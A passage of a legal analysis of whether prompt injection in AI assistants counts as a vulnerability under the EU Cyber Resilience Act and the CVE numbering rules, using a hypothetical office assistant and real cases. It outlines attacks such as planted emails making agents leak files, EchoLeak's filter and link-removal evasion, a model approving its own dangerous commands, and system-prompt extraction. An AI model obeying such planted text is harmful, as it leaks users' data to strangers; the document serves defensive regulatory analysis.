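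Manufacturers will find it harder to deny knowing about the weakness. The Act does not define when a vulnerability is "known". The European Commission's March 2026 draft treats vulnerabilities listed in a prominent public database, such as the CVE List, as known. A manufacturer may also learn of one through a researcher's private report, its own tests or prominent coverage in reliable media. Specialist publications have covered prompt injection for years. Under the draft, however, a report does not prove that a weakness is exploitable in a particular product, and the manufacturer may need a limited time to check. A could therefore argue that general articles about prompt injection contain nothing specific about its assistant. That argument works only until A tests the assistant, and from December 2027 Annex I will require regular security tests.

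The argument fails mainly because the Commission does not read the ban as absolute. Annex I's product requirements apply "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment. In the draft, the Commission concludes that manufacturers must weigh a vulnerability's severity, exploitability and potential impact, and decide whether they can release the product securely or need to fix the vulnerability first.

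The final guidance keeps this approach, according to *Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields. A manufacturer may weigh the danger of a vulnerability against a genuine reason to delay the fix briefly, such as that a slightly later release would fix other vulnerabilities too.

This weighing does not fit prompt injection well because it assumes a fix is coming, and A cannot promise that B's next model will ignore every planted sentence. The guidance on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the manufacturer's safeguards, is more useful for a lasting weakness. According to SCHUTZWERK, manufacturers must measure this risk against an appropriate level of security, taking into account the product's purpose, foreseeable use, and the people and assets it affects. An assistant that only drafts replies for the user to check and send could probably meet that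 standard. An assistant that processes strangers' mail and can send any file to anyone without asking probably could not, and keeping it off the market would not be absurd.

A court could interpret the Act more strictly than the Commission does. The phrase "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" contains no exception for small risks, and "where applicable" may only mean that some requirements are irrelevant to some products. On that reading, a manufacturer could not defend a release by arguing that a known exploitable vulnerability was tolerable. It would have to add safeguards until an adversary could no longer effectively use the weakness, which would then no longer be an exploitable vulnerability under Article 3(41). Manufacturers could still sell agents, but these would have fewer permissions.

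The ban also applies only when a product is placed on the market. In the draft, the European Commission treats every copy of a software version as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. If a researcher finds a new injection technique a month after a release, A must deal with it, but later downloads of the same version do not become unlawful.

The exemption for an assistant launched before December 2027 ends once its manufacturer substantially modifies it. For an agent, this may happen soon, because makers keep adding tools. According to Recital 39, new features typically widen the attack surface. A feature update can be a substantial modification if it changes what the product does and the manufacturer did not foresee this in its original risk assessment. Connecting an office assistant to the user's bank account would be a likely example.

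Apart from the ban, classifying susceptibility as a vulnerability places a fairly light burden on A. From December 2027 A would have to document it and reduce the risk. Annex I would not require A to publicly disclose an unfixed weakness, because that duty starts once a security update is available. Reporting is the greater burden, because A could have to report an attacker's successful injection even if it had built the assistant carefully.

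A should write down its reasons in any case. Freshfields describes a playbook in which ENISA suggests four options for each vulnerability: fix it now, mitigate it, accept it for a defined period, or defer it. The manufacturer records the decision, the reasons for it, a responsible person and a review date. A could record the model's susceptibility as an accepted risk and review it whenever B changes the model.

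These records may also matter in civil claims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by its failure to supply a security update it could have supplied.

### What officials, lawyers and scholars have published

No court, market surveillance authority or EU body seems to have published a view on whether susceptibility to prompt injection is a vulnerability under the Act. There also seems to be no academic work on the question.

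Ruohonen and Timmers examine vulnerability reporting and coordination in general. They consider the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability rather loose, and warn that suppliers who alone judge the evidence may report too little. The same problem arises when a supplier decides whether a weakness counts as a vulnerability, because it has an interest in saying no.

CMS's remark that the vulnerability typically lies in the integration is the closest thing to a published position, and it supports the view that susceptibility alone is not a vulnerability. But CMS does not analyse Article 3(40), and "typically" allows for vulnerabilities in the model itself. The remark also comes from a short client briefing, which would carry little weight in court.

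### Four findings about the office assistant

The dispute affects fewer cases than one might expect. The table's wide reading treats a product's susceptibility to injected instructions as a vulnerability, while the narrow reading counts only weaknesses in what the manufacturer built around the model.

| Finding | Wide reading | Narrow reading | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare model follows a planted sentence | Not a vulnerability of B's online service, but one of A's assistant if the sentence works there too | Not a vulnerability | Firm for B's service, uncertain for the assistant |
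| The sentence makes the assistant send files without confirmation | Exploitable vulnerability | Exploitable vulnerability | Firm |
| A tool server runs unchecked commands | Vulnerability, and exploitable if a stranger's text can reach it | Same | Very firm |
| The user switched off confirmations against the manual | Vulnerability, and exploitable if A could foresee the change | Vulnerability only if A designed the switch badly | Uncertain |

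Suppose a researcher types a planted sentence into B's test page and the model follows it. This shows little about A's assistant, because A's instructions, filters or confirmations might stop the same sentence. If the researcher then emails the sentence to the assistant and the assistant follows it too, A has a vulnerability on the wide reading, though perhaps not an exploitable one. On the narrow reading, A has a vulnerability only if something in the assistant lets the sentence cause harm.

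The choice of reading matters most for an assistant without any tools. Suppose a stranger's email makes the assistant's summary show a false bank account number for one of the user's suppliers, and the user pays the stranger. On the wide reading, the susceptibility is an exploitable vulnerability, since Annex I also requires products to protect the integrity of the data they process. On the narrow reading, A could argue that its program worked properly, although an authority might reply that A should have shown the original message next to the summary. A would be safer relying on the wide reading here.

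If the planted sentence makes the assistant send files without confirmation, the assistant has a vulnerability on both readings. This is true even if nothing malfunctioned and the user had given the assistant permission to send mail, because a product can work as designed and still have a weak design, and the user did not give that permission for a stranger's benefit. The assistant also fails the Annex I requirement to protect commands from unauthorised manipulation. Once a researcher reports a working example to A and A confirms it, the vulnerability is known. From December 2027, A would find it very hard to justify a new release without a safeguard.

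If C's tool server, a calendar program, runs commands hidden in an appointment's title, C's programmers have made a mistake that security specialists have recognised for decades. Identifying that mistake does not depend on any theory about AI models. The flaw is in C's product if C supplies the program commercially, and in A's product if A ships it with the assistant.

Strangers' text can reach the server through the user's assistant, for example when the assistant adds a meeting from an email to the calendar. This weakens any objection by C that only the user's own assistant can call the server. C would have a better objection if the assistant never used the faulty function. The European Commission's FAQs give the example of a router with a flaw in a software library whose functions the router never calls. The manufacturer should document the flaw, but it may remove the library in its next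 regular release instead of issuing a dedicated update.

Some tool servers are designed to run commands, such as those that give a coding agent access to a terminal, so running a command is not in itself a flaw. The relevant issue is which commands the agent may run without the user's approval.

The hardest case is when the user has switched confirmations off. A delivered the assistant with confirmations on, as required for a secure default configuration, and the manual warned against changing this. But under Article 6, a product must also meet Annex I under conditions of use that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A could reasonably have foreseen that users would switch confirmations off, because people get tired of approving every message and A built the switch.

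The warning in the manual does not solve the problem for A. Annex II already requires manufacturers to tell users about foreseeable misuse that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, so the warning is a separate duty. According to SCHUTZWERK, the final guidance does not let a manufacturer use a vague disclaimer to pass an unresolved design problem on to the customer. In its example, a note to use a product only in trusted networks does not replace a login on the product's control interface.

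The answer therefore depends largely on how the switch works. If one click permanently turns off approval for every action, the switch itself is probably a weakness in A's design, and there is a vulnerability on both readings. If the switch covers only recipients the user has already written to, and A clearly explains the effect when the user turns it on, an authority would probably accept the remaining risk. If the user had to edit the program's files to remove the confirmations, A could argue that these are not practical operational conditions, but that argument would fail if A knew that many customers were doing the same.

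A business customer might instead ask A to deliver the assistant with confirmations already off. The Act lets a manufacturer and a business user agree to depart from the secure default only for a tailor-made product. According to the European Commission's FAQs, minor customisation does not make a platform sold to many businesses tailor-made, so A would normally have to deliver its standard assistant with confirmations on.

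## Getting a CVE identifier for a prompt injection weakness

Company A's assistant can have a vulnerability under the Act but no CVE ID for it, because CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide whether to assign one under separate rules. These are the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. They are not law. Some are mandatory for CNAs, but many that matter for prompt injection are recommendations that leave room for judgment, so two careful CNAs can disagree about the same finding.

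Suppose a researcher has shown that a planted email makes A's office assistant send out contract files, and wants a CVE ID for the finding.

### What CNAs treat as a vulnerability

Under rule 4.1, a vulnerability is "an instance of one or more weaknesses" in a product that an attacker can use to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

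The word "instance" matters most for prompt injection. The general tendency of language models to follow planted text is a weakness, meaning a type of fault, and the route by which one email gets files out of A's assistant is an instance of it. A researcher who reports only the tendency will probably not get an ID, but one who demonstrates the route has a good case. The Act's definition is easier to satisfy on this point because it has no such word and includes "susceptibility".

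The CVE definition is wider than the Act's for purely remote services. The Act covers these services only as part of a product, but CNAs can assign IDs to flaws in standalone services too. The CVE record then carries a tag showing that the affected product exists only as a hosted service.

Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. This excludes most jailbreaks, because making a model write forbidden text does not give an attacker access to anything. A developer could call its content rules a security policy, but the rule's examples of security impact (more access for an attacker, less availability of a target) suggest that breaking content rules would not qualify.

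A CNA also cannot refuse an ID just because the product uses AI. Rule 4.2.3 prohibits CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, and lists artificial intelligence and cloud services among its examples. The CNA needs another reason to refuse, such as the lack of a security impact.

Version 4.2.0 expanded the rules on settings. CNAs should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, particularly if it behaves surprisingly or can be exploited directly. The researcher can rely on this rule if A ships the assistant with confirmations off. If the user turned them off, CNAs should not treat the change as a vulnerability, provided it is well documented and the user was authorised. The Act is stricter, because it also requires A to consider reasonably foreseeable conditions of use.

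If company C wrote its calendar tool server to steal files, the server is malicious code, and rule 4.1.7 bars CNAs from calling general-purpose malicious code a vulnerability. If an intruder tampered with a legitimate server, a CNA may assign an ID for the altered product. In both cases, A's assistant could still have its own vulnerability, for example if it never checks whether a tool description has changed since the user approved it.

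### Getting past an imperfect defence

Many makers of agents put a filter in front of the model to detect injected instructions, but every such filter misses some. Under rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation has a flaw of its own. Similarly, an antivirus scanner does not have a vulnerability just because it misses a new virus.

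If A uses such a filter and the researcher rewords the email until it gets through, the filter therefore has no vulnerability. A could go further and argue that the model's training against injected instructions is also an imperfect defence, so no successful injection deserves an ID.

This argument has some force, because nobody promises that training will stop every injection. But it leaves out the weakness behind the defence. Operating systems shuffle the layout of a program's memory to make bugs harder to exploit, but an attacker who defeats the shuffling still needs a bug, and that bug gets the CVE ID. Similarly, A's filter and B's training each protect a program that sends files to strangers whenever a model's output contains a request to do so, and rule 4.1.6 does not excuse that behaviour.

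A confirmation step is a different kind of defence because ordinary code enforces it. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents, includes one that asks a person for consent before running Python code. According to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from the European vulnerability-numbering project GCVE, a crafted prompt could call this tool through a second tool and pass a setting that suppressed the consent request. Amazon assigned the weakness CVE-2026-78379 and a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

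The same page lists CVE-2026-77931 in MoviePilot, an open-source media program with an AI agent. MoviePilot checked commands against a list of dangerous ones, but the model could set the option that confirmed a dangerous command. A planted web page could therefore get the model to both request and approve the attacker's command. This defence comes close to being fundamentally ineffective.

### One identifier or several

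A CNA should assign separate IDs to vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently, which is the main test for how many IDs to assign. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign only one.

The email attack depended on both B's susceptible model and A's missing confirmation. Under rule 4.1.10, CNAs should treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability. The example in the rules is a memory overflow that happens only after a number has overflowed. Here, the files leave only if the model follows the email and A's program then sends them. One ID for A's assistant is therefore the better result, although two might seem right because either company could stop the attack alone.

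The number of CVE IDs changes if the assistant has a second way to leak data. Suppose it also displays images from any web address, and an injected instruction makes the model put text from a contract into an image's address. A confirmation step for email would not stop this leak, so the weakness behind it should get its own CVE ID.

A researcher who finds a new wording that works after A's fix has a weaker claim to a new CVE ID. When a fix is incomplete, a CNA may treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability, and may either assign a new ID or use the old one. If A only blocked certain phrases, the old ID is probably enough, because the route out stayed open. A new ID makes more sense if A closed the route and the researcher found a flaw in the code that closed it.

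Assigning IDs is simpler when products share code. If A and a competitor use the same flawed open-source agent library, rule 4.2.13 requires a single CVE ID for both.

B's model is harder because A does not ship its code. A only uses its functions, which makes rule 4.2.14 the relevant one. The answer turns on whether there is a secure way to use the other product:

- If there is a secure way, CNAs must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation.
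- If there is no secure way, they must assign one ID in total.
- If they are unsure, they should assign separate IDs.

The researcher should ask for an ID for A's assistant and not for B's model. A program can use a susceptible model fairly safely if it limits the tools or asks for approval. Someone could argue that no secure way to use a language model exists, since every model sometimes follows planted text, and that one ID should cover B's model and every product built on it. That overstates the problem, and uncertainty on this point also leads to separate IDs. A single ID would also be nearly useless to customers, who could not tell from it whether their own assistant gives away files.

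The same reasoning applies to the Model Context Protocol. Tool descriptions have to enter the model's input, but an agent's program can show them to the user first and reject later changes to them. An agent that does neither has its own vulnerability, and the protocol does not need a CVE ID for it.

If A and B are both CNAs and A believes the fault is in B's model, rule 4.2.16.6 requires A to notify B and give B the first opportunity to assign the CVE identifier. This rule already applies, whereas the Act's duty to report flaws to component suppliers begins in December 2027.

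### The supplier decides first

The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first opportunity to assign an ID, and that CNA is often the supplier. If A is not a CNA, as is true of many companies its size, the researcher would go to another CNA whose scope covers the finding, or to a CNA of last resort, which takes cases that no other CNA covers. ENISA is also a CNA, and it covers vulnerabilities that European CSIRTs find or that are reported to them, provided no CNA with a more specific scope covers them.

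If the finding is public and the supplier's CNA refuses to assign an ID or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root takes over. Roots are organisations that supervise groups of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an ID no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal.

If the finding is still private and the supplier does not consider it a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure. If the supplier accepts that it is a vulnerability but does not want to assign an ID, the researcher can, without a dispute, ask a CNA of last resort for one, or assign it directly if the researcher is a CNA with a suitable scope. Version 4.2.0 introduced this distinction.

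The 72-hour period is less useful for prompt injection than it seems. In the minutes of its January meeting, the CVE Board (2026), which governs the CVE Program, described the period as starting only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, and the parties to an injection report tend to disagree about whether one does. The published rule instead counts a supplier's silence for 72 hours as a refusal, and the August version kept that wording.

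The Board was discussing a case in which a supplier that was also a CNA did not at first regard the flaw a researcher had reported as a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the dispute on the researcher's behalf with the Root at MITRE, the US non-profit that administers the programme, and eventually published the record itself. The minutes do not name the companies or the flaw.

If a supplier finds that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no equivalent rule covers a supplier's finding that there is none. If a CNA cannot decide after an honest effort, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning an ID so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue under a common name. Under these rules, a researcher who reports a well-documented injection that moves someone's data should usually get an ID.

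Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available, so neither the researcher nor A needs to have one. A CNA must not assign an ID to a vulnerability that nobody intends to disclose publicly, and should not assign one to a vulnerability in an agent that a company built only for its own staff.

Rule 4.1.13 also lets CNAs recognise new vulnerabilities as attitudes shift, as happened when unencrypted connections stopped being acceptable. An assistant that acts on emails from strangers without asking the user may have looked like an ordinary convenience in 2024, but a CNA could reasonably treat that behaviour as a vulnerability now.

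### Labels and statistics

Each CVE record has to name the vulnerability's type or cause, usually with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software faults. The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, defines it as a weakness in products that build a model's input so that the model fails to tell outside text from the developer's instructions.

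The advice on using CWE-1427 is narrower than its description suggests. The entry is meant for faults in how a product neutralises outside text when it builds the input. Another entry may fit better if the real problem is the product's use of third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", so CWE-1427 is not always the right label for the email attack. Jailbreaking may also need a different entry.

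CNAs file some prompt injection cases under command injection or missing access checks, so the number of CWE-1427 records is a poor measure of the problem. CIRCL listed 29 such records in mid-November 2026, and GCVE listed 19 a month earlier, though the two databases may not cover the same records.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried a broader count that does not depend on labels, covering about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. A system of AI agents, in which one agent checks another's classification, sorted the records into three groups: unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain (conventional flaws in AI software and its components), and attacks on AI models. About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Supply-chain flaws made up about 1.05% of all records, and attacks on models only 0.52%, or fewer than 700.

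Prompt injection is only one kind of attack on a model, so its share must be even smaller. The figures also depend on the text of the records, which is often a few vague sentences. Maugeri recommends adding the full advisories in future work. The proportions still seem plausible, because conventional flaws in AI software are easy to recognise and already have an established place in the catalogue.

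The CVE Program has tried to write guidance for the harder cases. In January 2025 its AI working group was drafting a document on when to assign IDs (CVE Board, 2025). The group also surveyed its members about specific cases, and the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). By 1 October it had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, which covered prompt injection among other topics. The group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

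No version of the playbook seems to have been published by early December 2026, and the list of changes in version 4.2.0 of the rules contains nothing specific to AI. The programme's attention may have moved to the flood of reports that AI tools now produce. In July it held a forum on those reports, with more than 700 registered participants, which ended without clear consensus on how far to change the programme (CVE Program, 2026). Until the playbook appears, a CNA has only the general rules and other CNAs' records to go by.

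### How CNAs have handled actual cases

GitLab, which makes a platform for software development, assigned CVE-2024-3303 to a flaw in its own product. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only some users may see. According to CIRCL, a researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme, GitLab scored it 6.4, and new versions fixed it. GitLab reserved the ID in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025. It treated the flaw as a vulnerability, presumably because the issue should have stayed private whatever the model did.

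EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security described in June 2025, is closer to the email attack on A's assistant. A single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's internal data without the user clicking anything. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot fetched the email as background material. The injected text then led the model to put internal data into the web address of an image, and the user's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image.

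The researchers got the attack past the filter for injected instructions by wording the email as if it addressed a person. They wrote the link in an unusual format that Copilot's link removal did not recognise, and routed the request through a Microsoft address that the browser was set to trust. Under rule 4.1.6, evading the filter would not count as a vulnerability by itself, but the gap in the link removal looks much more like a specific flaw. Microsoft assigned a single ID, CVE-2025-32711, with a score of 9.3, and fixed the problem on its own servers. It said it knew of no affected customers.

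Many of the newer records concern coding agents. Windsurf, an AI code editor, added file names to the user's request, so anyone who could get a file with a carefully chosen name into a project could give instructions to the model. The security company Tenable, not Windsurf's maker, assigned CVE-2025-36730 and gave it a modest severity score of 4.6. CIRCL's copy of the record lists one affected version and no fixed version.

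DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source coding agent, had a related fault in the function that collects a project's documentation for the model. This one was patched, in version 2.53.0. Its record, CVE-2026-123653, lists CWE-1427 and a second weakness, accepting untrusted data together with trusted data, in line with the mapping advice.

An attacker could exploit mcp-remote, a small program that connects agents to remote tool servers, without a model following any instructions. A hostile server could reply with a crafted address for its login page, and mcp-remote passed that address to the operating system in a way that could run a command hidden in it. Researchers at the software company JFrog disclosed the flaw in July 2025 as CVE-2025-6514, with a severity score of 9.6, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. The flaw would have been a vulnerability under any reading of the CVE rules or the Act.

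Context7, a tool server that supplies programming documentation to coding agents, is an intermediate case. Its users could attach custom instructions for AI agents to a library's documentation, and an attacker could use this feature to make other people's agents steal passwords and delete files. According to GCVE, the server delivered those instructions in response to ordinary documentation requests. The weakness was in the server's design, since the code worked as its makers intended. VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, published CVE-2026-75130 in August 2026, more than five months after the flaw became public.

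In one of the milder cases, a logged-in user could prompt the chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 and scored it 5.3, with a low loss of confidentiality as the only impact. According to the CVE description, the instructions could help an attacker prepare further injections. Another CNA might well have found no security impact.

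Some weaknesses receive CVE IDs even though the supplier declined the report. The blog flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* describes three command-injection flaws that the security company Phoenix Security confirmed in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's disclosure programme reportedly closed two of the three as informational, but all three received CVE IDs in April 2026 (CVE-2026-35020 to 35022). The author, who is openly hostile to Anthropic, suggests that the company regarded the behaviour as working as designed. Anthropic's decision may have been reasonable, since one of the flaws is exploited through an environment variable, a setting on the user's own computer, and someone who can already change that setting may not gain much. Anthropic was not a CNA at the time, so it did not decide whether the flaws received CVE IDs.

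### What suppliers accept

A researcher's chances depend heavily on the supplier's own policy, and the large AI companies draw the line in different places.

Since June 2024, Microsoft has issued CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, which explains why EchoLeak has one. Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems grades a prompt injection by its effect on other people. An attack that takes another user's data ranks as critical if it requires no click, and lower if it does.

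Google announced in November 2024 that it would also issue CVE IDs for critical flaws in Google Cloud that require no action from customers. A year later it started a bug bounty for AI products that pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for the most serious reports. Google gave two examples of prompt injections that would qualify. One makes a smart home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Google asked users to submit complaints about a model's output through the product's feedback function.

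OpenAI (2025) is more restrictive about CVE IDs. As a CNA, it generally assigns them for flaws in software it distributes but not for problems on its servers. The flaw must be exploitable and important, and jailbreaks are out of scope. A serious injection against an agent that runs on OpenAI's servers may therefore get no CVE ID.

The researcher may still be paid for the report. OpenAI has a separate safety bug bounty for attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent and causes harm or leaks data, as long as the attack works at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme accepts issues that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but an injection that usually fails can still be dangerous because an attacker can keep repeating it.

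OpenAI's position on servers is in tension with rule 4.2.3, under which a CNA must not refuse an ID solely because a product runs in the cloud. OpenAI could reply that an ID mainly helps customers who have to act, and that its policy only states what it will "generally" do. The rules also cover suppliers that announce in advance that they will not assign an ID. If the vulnerability is public, a Root then decides. A researcher who has published an injection against such a service can use this route.

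Anthropic has been a CNA since 28 July 2026. Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* gives its scope as the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This scope is wider than OpenAI's practice, at least on paper, because it includes services. Anthropic now takes vulnerability reports through a bug bounty on HackerOne. If the disputed Claude Code reports had arrived in August, Anthropic would have had the first opportunity to assign the IDs, and the researchers would have had to file a dispute to overturn a refusal.

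A new rule in version 4.2.0 of the CNA rules requires a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict the steps needed to assign it and publish the record. A CNA that does not offer this loses its right to decide first whether to assign an ID. The rule may matter for bug bounties because they often require secrecy.

AI companies also find flaws in other people's products. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a participating lab must let the supplier assign the ID if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, the lab may publish a record 72 hours after contacting the supplier, if no other CNA has done so. It should not assign an ID if the vulnerable set-up is unsupported or has little relevance to security in practice. If such a lab found the flaw in A's assistant, a public CVE record for it could appear within days.

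### What an identifier changes under the Act

A manufacturer's reporting duty depends on whether its product contains an actively exploited vulnerability, and Article 3 does not mention CVE IDs. The CRA and the CVE system also cover different things, as some typical cases show.

| Case | CVE ID? | Report under the Act if attackers exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injection makes a browser-only chatbot leak a customer's data | Depends on the supplier's policy | No, unless the chatbot supports a product |
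| The same flaw in the server behind an installed assistant | Depends on the supplier's policy | Yes |
| User turned off confirmations despite clear documentation | Probably not | Possibly, if the maker could foresee it |
| Flaw in a library that A and a competitor share | One ID for both products | Yes, by each maker whose own product attackers have exploited |
| Jailbreak that only produces forbidden text | No | Probably not |

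The situation in the second row is the most likely to surprise a manufacturer. A company that follows OpenAI's practice may have no CVE ID for a flaw on its server, and its security team may be used to treating such flaws as internal matters. But if the server belongs to an installed product, the flaw counts as a flaw in that product under the Act.

An ID is still useful as evidence. If A assigns one to a weakness in its own assistant, it has accepted that the weakness is exploitable and affects security, and it could hardly tell an authority that no vulnerability exists. An ID from another CNA is weaker evidence because it records an outsider's judgment. A can dispute the record, which can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation if the dispute remains open. The lack of an ID proves little either way, since it may result from a supplier's policy or an unpublished finding.

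The date of the record also matters, because the Commission's draft guidance treats a listed vulnerability as a known one. From December 2027, a CVE record for A's assistant would therefore make it difficult for A to release a new version without dealing with the flaw. A record is much weaker evidence of attacks. The US agency CISA adds a note to many records on whether exploitation has occurred, and for the CWE-1427 records for GitLab, Windsurf, Context7 and REMS it reports either no exploitation or only a public demonstration.

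A manufacturer should not wait for a CVE ID before notifying under the Act that a flaw is being exploited. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign IDs to flaws that will become public, and attackers may be using a flaw long before that. The deadlines also start at different times. A CNA must publish its record within 72 hours of disclosing the ID, whereas the Act's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation.

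The EU also has a catalogue, the European vulnerability database, which ENISA runs under the NIS 2 Directive. Flaws that already have a CVE ID get a second number there. One example is a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in AI agent. According to *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, Atlas exposed privileged browser functions to pages on OpenAI's own sites, and an attacker could have reached those functions through a flaw in the company's forum. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-11326* lists the Atlas flaw as EUVD-2026-34776.

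Under Article 17(5), ENISA adds publicly known vulnerabilities reported under the Act to the European vulnerability database, in agreement with the manufacturer, once a security update or another corrective or mitigating measure is available. The article does not require a CVE ID or a complete fix. If A reported the email attack and then added a confirmation step, the weakness could enter the database even if no CNA had assigned it a CVE ID.

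## Deciding whether the vulnerability is actively exploited

Company A has to report a vulnerability in its assistant only once it is actively exploited. Under Article 3(42) of the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited if "reliable evidence" shows that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the system owner's permission.

Recital 68 describes the typical case as a security breach that the manufacturer has traced to a malicious actor's use of a flaw in its product. It excludes vulnerabilities discovered without malicious intent through "good faith testing, investigation, correction or disclosure". This exclusion fits the definition in Article 3(42), because a researcher acting in good faith is not a malicious actor. The mention of a breach is harder to reconcile with the definition, which requires only exploitation. Recitals help a court interpret a law but cannot override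 its articles.

The US agency CISA uses a similar definition for its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and Ruohonen and Timmers discuss the two together. CISA looks for evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. The Act refers to exploitation in general, which suits prompt injection better because the attacker need not run any code.

### What makes evidence reliable

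The Act does not define "reliable evidence". The phrase concerns the quality of the evidence and does not require certainty, so A need not identify the attacker or reconstruct every step of the attack. In its draft guidance, the European Commission treats a manufacturer as aware of exploitation once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, so the evidence very probably need not meet a higher standard.

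The European Commission's FAQs give examples of where evidence of exploitation may come from. A customer may notice unusual activity, a security company may publish a report on attacks, or a government agency may alert the manufacturer. The manufacturer's telemetry, the data that a product sends back about its operation, may also reveal an attack. The FAQs add that the reporting rules do not oblige manufacturers to monitor these channels.

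Suppose a customer complains that the assistant sent contracts to an unknown address. A has to investigate, but the complaint alone does not show that an injection occurred. The model may have picked the wrong recipient by itself, or an intruder may have stolen the customer's password.

SAFECode, an industry association for software security, lists four strong signs of active exploitation:

- A manufacturer confirms that attackers compromised customers' systems through the vulnerability.
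- Telemetry shows attempts succeeding.
- Threat intelligence describes attackers using the vulnerability.
- Forensic evidence links a breach to the vulnerability.

SAFECode's list applies well to AI agents, although it was not written for them. In an injection case, A will often be able to establish easily that files left the system but have trouble establishing why.

The FAQs also mention honeypots, which are decoy systems that lure attackers. A could connect its assistant to a decoy mailbox and a folder of worthless documents. If a stranger's email made the assistant send those documents, A would have unusually good evidence of exploitation, because no real user could have sent them by mistake. The FAQs accept honeypots as a way of learning about active exploitation, although a strict reader of recital 68 could object that nobody suffered a breach.

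### Who counts as a malicious actor

The planted text usually reveals its writer's purpose. A hidden paragraph that tells an AI model to collect contracts and email them to an outside address shows malicious intent, even if nobody ever identifies the writer.

Security researchers are the main group that recital 68 excludes. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*, researchers at Salt Labs got the AI agent Manus to run code hidden in an email, and Meta fixed the flaw through its bug bounty programme. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a larger demonstration that the security company Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. A web page with hidden instructions made the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser message every contact in a WhatsApp account. Zenity found more than 20 security issues in AI browsers and extensions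 from five companies.

Findings like these do not trigger the reporting duty, however serious they are. The European Commission's FAQs say the same about findings from a laboratory that tests a product on the manufacturer's behalf. Both examples assume no evidence of earlier malicious use. The researcher may have found the technique on a criminal's website, so A should ask anyone who reports an injection whether they have seen it in use. Once an attacker successfully uses a published demonstration against A's customers, A has to notify.

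Testing an injection on strangers' mailboxes without their permission may break other laws, but the recital's exclusion depends on the tester's purpose. Someone who copies customers' files and demands money to keep quiet is not acting in good faith, even if they call themselves a researcher.

Companies that plant instructions to promote themselves are harder to classify. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the user's assistant with a ready-made prompt. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies by examining AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found a similar tactic in 17 research papers, which contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers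 for a favourable verdict.

Neither group was doing security work in good faith, but neither resembles a thief. A company could argue that planting such text is aggressive marketing, like manipulating search results. An authority could reply that secretly changing what someone's assistant recommends works against that person, which is malicious enough. The authority's argument is stronger when the possible harm is greater, for example if the instruction steers users towards an unsuitable loan. Self-promotion that only adds a favourable adjective to a summary probably does not qualify as malicious.

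An injection can also happen by accident. If a newsletter asks its readers to forward it to all their colleagues, A's assistant might do so. A has then learned of a weakness, but there is no active exploitation because there is no malicious actor.

### When planted text becomes exploitation

Hostile text on a web page shows an attempted attack, but exploitation requires an agent to have followed that text. The Act's words "has exploited" suggest that an attempt must succeed to count. For its catalogue, CISA also counts serious attempts that fail, for instance because the target was a decoy.

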